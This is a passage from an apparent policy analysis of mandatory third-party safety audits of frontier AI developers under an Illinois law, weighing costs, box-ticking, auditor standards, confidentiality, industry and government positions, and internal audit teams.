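Illinois has avoided one of these problems by exempting smaller companies from the start. It could still repeat the other, since auditors who are unsure what the law expects may test everything to protect themselves. AI auditors have nothing comparable to the decades-old accounting rules that financial auditors had. The first audits could therefore cost much more than later ones.

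Delaying a release could cost far more than the audit fee. If Lakeshore expects a new model to bring in a tenth of its $900 million annual revenue, each month of delay would cost about $7.5 million in sales. The Illinois audit doesn't delay releases, so this cost would arise mainly under a law that required an audit before each one.

It also depends on what the auditor examines. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* compares three layers of audit work:

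| Layer | Example | Cost | Disruption to releases | How fast findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the filters block dangerous answers? | High | High | Fast |
| Surrounding systems | Do the logs record every use of an unreleased model? | Medium | Medium | At a moderate rate |
| Governance | Can the safety team stop a release? | Low | Low | Slowly |

These ratings are the judgement of the researchers who proposed them, not measurements, but they explain why governments might start with governance. However, the least burdensome checks are also the furthest from the source of the danger, since a company could have good reporting lines and still have a model that helps people make weapons. A 90-day review of each model would be very disruptive in an industry where major releases come about 110 days apart. It would add less of a burden for developers that already give outside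 testers time with a model before release.

### Box-ticking and false reassurance

An audit becomes box-ticking when the auditor checks only that a procedure took place, not whether it achieved anything. For example, if Lakeshore has promised to hold a safety meeting after each release, a ten-minute call with no agenda would satisfy such an auditor.

*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) supports the Illinois law but warns that nobody can meaningfully audit the vague commitments in several current frameworks. It suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves, and that other states set minimum standards for the frameworks. The second proposal would do more, because better guidance for auditors cannot strengthen a developer's weak commitments. It would also move some decisions about acceptable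 risk from companies to states, which many opponents of regulation want to avoid.

Even a careful audit may reassure people too much. Suppose four of ten developers have a serious flaw that they have missed. With the auditor from the first example and s at 0.5, each flaw has a 65% chance of escaping the audit. On average, 2.6 of the four flawed developers would therefore receive a clean report, along with the six sound ones if the auditor raises no false alarms. About 30% of the developers with clean reports would still have a serious flaw, compared with 40% of all ten before the audit. A clean report would therefore give a hospital useful information, but the hospital would be wrong to read "independently audited" as "safe".

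Audits could make matters worse if they led developers to relax. If Lakeshore's staff began to rely on the auditor and their own miss rate rose from 20% to about 31%, the joint miss rate would return to 20% and the audit would have achieved nothing. Audits could also make developers more careful, since people tend to keep better records when they know someone will read them. The factories in Gujarat cut their emissions once auditors had reason to report honestly, which is some evidence that audits can improve behaviour.

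The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois Act to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose information and largely leaves the public to judge it. The comparison is apt, but an investor who misreads a company's accounts mostly risks their own money, while the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model or had any reason to read the audit report. The reports will protect them only if somebody with power over the developer, such as a large customer, an insurer or the Attorney General, acts on the findings.

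### Can auditors work without settled standards?

The industry's main objection to the Illinois audit was that it came too early. In a letter asking Governor Pritzker to veto the bill, NetChoice argued that the necessary auditing standards, certifying bodies and methods "simply do not exist", and that companies could face millions of dollars in penalties for missing a requirement they had no way to meet. CTA, the trade association for consumer technology companies, added that there were too few qualified auditors. It wanted lawmakers to first evaluate how other states' AI laws had worked.

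The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that a legal requirement will encourage people to develop the missing methods. It also points out that an auditor can check whether a company kept its own promises without an agreed definition of a safe model. This is a good answer to the claim that the audit is impossible, but it works only because the audit doesn't cover whether the promises are good enough, which is the question most people care about.

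Waiting for results from other states would also be less informative than CTA suggests because, as Akerman notes, neither California nor New York has a clear way yet to verify that developers follow their frameworks. Several more years of unverified reports would not show how often companies break their promises.

The companies have since weakened the argument that suitable auditors don't exist. On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that the signatories of its voluntary accord had agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). That is a year before the first Illinois audits. But the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, so the signatories may find it easier to hire one than developers subject to the Illinois audits will.

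Another worry is that standards written today will soon be obsolete. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, also thinks lawmakers cannot write perfect rules and freeze them. It favours the FRONTIER Act's licensing system, which sets one goal and lets competing organisations improve their own methods of checking whether it is met.

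This would keep the law flexible, but as long as developers choose their own verifiers, competition could encourage leniency as well as better methods. Revoking a verifier's licence also requires evidence that the verifier was wrong. That evidence would accumulate quickly for a common problem such as faulty brakes, but catastrophes are rare, so a verifier could approve inadequate safeguards for years before anyone could prove they were inadequate.

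### Leaks, and rivals that escape the audit

Chamber of Progress, a trade group that lists Google, Apple and Amazon among its partners, also opposed the Illinois bill. Its founder, Adam Kovacevich, objected that the bill would force companies to expose sensitive systems, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Developers will indeed have to give auditors everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

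The phrase "reasonably necessary" creates the danger but also limits it, since a compliance auditor would struggle to justify asking for a copy of the model's weights. The legislature also amended the bill to clarify auditors' qualifications and how they must protect proprietary information, according to the radio station Rewind 93.5. The objection is stronger against a deep adequacy assessment.

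A company that submits to an audit may also be at a disadvantage if its rivals do not, more because of the findings than the fee. If Lakeshore publishes an audit report listing six deviations from its framework and a competitor publishes nothing, customers may conclude that Lakeshore is more careless. This discourages voluntary audits, especially thorough ones, and is a good argument for making audits compulsory. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez gave a similar reason for supporting the Illinois bill, telling WIRED that it would help "establish a baseline that every leading AI developer is expected to meet".

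Making audits mandatory removes the competitive disadvantage of being audited only among companies that the law covers. Foreign developers with no business in Illinois and rivals below the compute or revenue limit can still avoid the audit. The disadvantage is minor if an audit costs a fraction of a percent of revenue and delays nothing. It would be serious if the law let auditors stop releases for months, because customers could switch to an unaudited model.

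### Who wants audits to be compulsory?

Frontier developers are less hostile to compulsory audits than the trade groups. Anthropic says it was the first AI developer to support the Illinois bill. OpenAI endorsed it too, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told WIRED that clear expectations about safety and accountability matter as AI becomes more capable. OpenAI sees the nearly identical state laws as the basis of a national standard and calls this approach "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

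Their support carries some weight, since both companies will have to pay for audits and publish the results. But both already had frameworks and worked with outside evaluators, so a check against their own rules requires relatively little of them. They may also prefer one modest standard to a stricter law later.

The trade groups objected more to the audits than to the rest of the bill. CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), from an association of communications and technology firms, supports "thoughtful and workable" AI governance but cites "significant practical and implementation concerns" about the audits. NetChoice asked legislators to remove the audit provisions if they would not reject the whole bill.

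The Trump administration accepts outside auditing but prefers to keep it voluntary. According to *Baker Botts' Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation in favour of self-policing. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that form a "moat" against competitors. He and President Trump have emphasised enforcing existing law instead, and the administration's AI task force is considering how liability laws might apply to AI companies.

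Ferguson's warning is reasonable for any costly licence, but the Illinois audit applies to the largest companies and spares most of their challengers. Liability is a limited alternative, because a company with Lakeshore's $900 million in revenue could not pay for a $10 billion catastrophe, and the threat of a lawsuit would therefore give it too little reason to prevent one. The administration has not ruled out compulsion. The National Law Review points to a sentence near the end of the accord suggesting that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

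New York legislators removed their audit requirement during months of negotiations in which, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, industry had heavy influence. Illinois legislators kept theirs but, Rewind 93.5 reports, moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028, ruled out private lawsuits and responded to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and the advocacy group Secure AI.

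Independent auditing has supporters in both parties in Congress. Representative Obernolte, a Republican, included independent evaluation among the main aims of the FRONTIER Act, which he said "focuses oversight on the largest developers" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The Democrat Sam Liccardo told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already supported third-party auditing. They may disagree once the details are debated, because a developer can welcome a compliance audit and still oppose an assessor who judges its thresholds.

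Safety groups generally want more than Illinois requires. Brundage and colleagues, for example, want auditors to judge adequacy too. Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to push companies to fix gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. This would address a weakness of the Illinois scheme, which doesn't require developers to follow their auditors' recommendations.

### An audit team inside the company

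An internal audit team is a possible middle course. Its members work for the company but report directly to the board, so the managers they examine don't control their findings. Listed companies and banks commonly have such teams. A chief audit executive proposes a work plan based on the company's main risks, and the board approves it.

Self-assessment appeals to frontier developers because an internal team can see unreleased models, attend release meetings and return the following week, all without sending secrets outside the company. At Lakeshore, such a team could have examined the engineers' use of the new model in September 2028, before any customer had it, while an annual outside auditor might have arrived five months later.

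The team's weakness is that it may share the company's assumptions. In the earlier example, suppose only 20% of Lakeshore's misses lie outside an internal team's remit, but the team overlooks half of the others because its members think like their colleagues. The joint miss rate would be 12%, slightly lower than the 13% for the outside auditor with the narrower remit. The numbers are invented, but a less independent team with a wide remit could plausibly find as much as an outsider who has to stay within the framework.

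An internal audit function would not give the public the same assurance as an external audit, however. The board receives the findings but has no general duty to publish them, and its members may want the next model to go on sale quickly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* cites earlier work by Jonas Schuett on how hard it is to preserve independence in fast-moving companies led by their founders. A chief audit executive would have little protection if the founder could dismiss them, so the board should control the executive's appointment, pay and removal.

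The EU code of practice requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage systemic risk, and to have the results reported to the board or an equivalent body. It doesn't specify whether that person must come from outside the company.

The White House accord combines internal and external checks, and the board committee oversees both. The internal team could save the outside auditor time by supplying well-organised evidence, and the auditor could repeat some of the team's tests to check whether its work was reliable. But the accord does not require publication, so outsiders may learn only that the process took place.

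Its timetable is also hurried. CNA reports that the companies agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor. They will aim to have the board committee review compliance by the same date. By then, the committee can check whether the company has set up the system, but it is unlikely to have an auditor's considered view of whether the system works.

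It would be sensible to require any large developer to have an internal team, particularly for risks that arise before release. But such a team is a poor replacement for an outside audit because it cannot resolve the public's main doubt about self-assessment, whether the company reports what it finds. Outside auditors also rely on the developer's threat modelling for much of what they examine, and on monitoring to learn about later changes. The table compares the three safeguards, using the Illinois audit as the example of a mandatory audit.

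| | Developer's threat modelling | Compulsory outside audit | Post-release monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before and during training, and again before release | Once a year, whether or not a release is near | Continuously after release |
| Knowledge | Detailed knowledge of the model; predictions about attackers | Records, staff and systems that the auditor can reach | Actual use, including attacks that nobody predicted |
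| Independence | Very little; the developer sets and can change its own thresholds | Partial; an outsider does the work, but the developer chooses and pays | Very little; officials mostly learn of incidents that the law makes reportable |
| Cost | Safety staff, computing power and expert tests for each major model | Roughly $300,000 to $1 million or more for the fee, plus staff time | Computing power and investigators, rising with the number of users |
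| Typical blind spot | Threats that staff did not imagine, and thresholds that suit the company | Flaws in the framework itself, and changes since the last audit | Help that a user needs only once, and models running on other people's computers |
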